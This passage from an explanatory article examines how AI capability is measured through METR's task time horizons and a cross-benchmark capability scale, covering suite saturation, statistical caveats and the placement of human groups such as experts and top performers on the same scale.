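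METR's original suite has a similar join. Roughly the easiest quarter of its tasks are very short software actions, and most of the rest are longer. Success on a long task can require many correct steps in a row, which magnifies small improvements. If a system's success rate on each step rises from 90% to 95%, its chance of getting ten steps in a row right rises from 35% to 60%. Lewis finds that the frontier's score started rising faster around when systems moved from the short tasks to the longer ones.

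The flat stretch in Nguyen and Fithian's curve is another reason for doubt. Frontier models crossed most of it between 2023 and 2025, as horizons rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 110 minutes for o3, so longer horizons were unusually easy to gain in those years.

The case is weaker for the Rosetta Stone scale, which can allow for steeper tests because it estimates a slope for each benchmark. For the case to hold there, the new benchmarks would also have to measure a different mixture of abilities. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive, since steeper slopes are also compatible with a real acceleration. Older benchmarks may look less steep because most systems in the data score near the maximum on them. Still, the agreement between the two indices is weaker support than it would be if their tests had developed independently.

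### The top of METR's range

Time horizon measurements saturate like any other test. Version 1.1, which METR released in January 2026, had more tasks than the original. METR (2026) re-estimated only 14 of the 33 systems it had measured before, partly because some were no longer available. By March, the suite was nearly saturated again. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had few very long tasks, and for these METR had more often estimated human completion times instead of measuring them. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

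In November 2026 METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) says the update shows that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Ho and colleagues' formula, fitted a year earlier, gives about 36 hours for a system 0.67 units above GPT-5. That is close to a working week, which is a good match for a single system, especially as METR had changed its tasks in between.

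The match holds only for the kind of work in METR's suite. The update also included tasks that require judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares horizons converted from Epoch AI's index with figures for work inside two AI companies, at a success rate of 80%. The converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A horizon in hours therefore needs its conditions stated, as expected runs do in cricket.

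### People on the same scale

Another way to give the scale meaning is to put people on it. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added groups of people to the Rosetta Stone data as though they were AI systems, using human scores from earlier studies.

| Group | Capability | Some of the scores behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | 34.5% on MMLU, 79.7% on TriviaQA (general knowledge) |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | 96.8% on GSM8K, 21.9% on GPQA Diamond |
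| Domain expert | 2.54 | 69.7% and 81.2% on GPQA Diamond |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | 35% on FrontierMath |
| Top performer | 4.53 | 90% on GeoBench (recognising places in pictures), 90% on MATH |

GPT-5 scores 2.81 in this version of the data, between a single expert and a committee. The lab expects AI to match the top performers in October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028.

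These landmarks help with order, but the distances between them come from the assumed curve. Most groups have only two to four scores. The generalists' 21.9% on GPQA Diamond is below the 25% expected from guessing, so it mainly shows that the test was too hard for them. The top performers' two scores come from different people, a leading player of a geography game and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The committee's FrontierMath score comes from teams that had only four and a half hours.

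People and AI systems also find different things difficult. The lab left out eight of the 38 benchmarks, mostly tests of common sense, because they are easy for people and have historically been hard for AI. With those eight included, the average human ranks above the experts. Average people had mostly taken the common-sense tests, while the experts had taken scientific ones. When the lab estimated some of the missing scores, most of the expert groups moved back above the average human, but the average human still ranked higher than the lab thought plausible.
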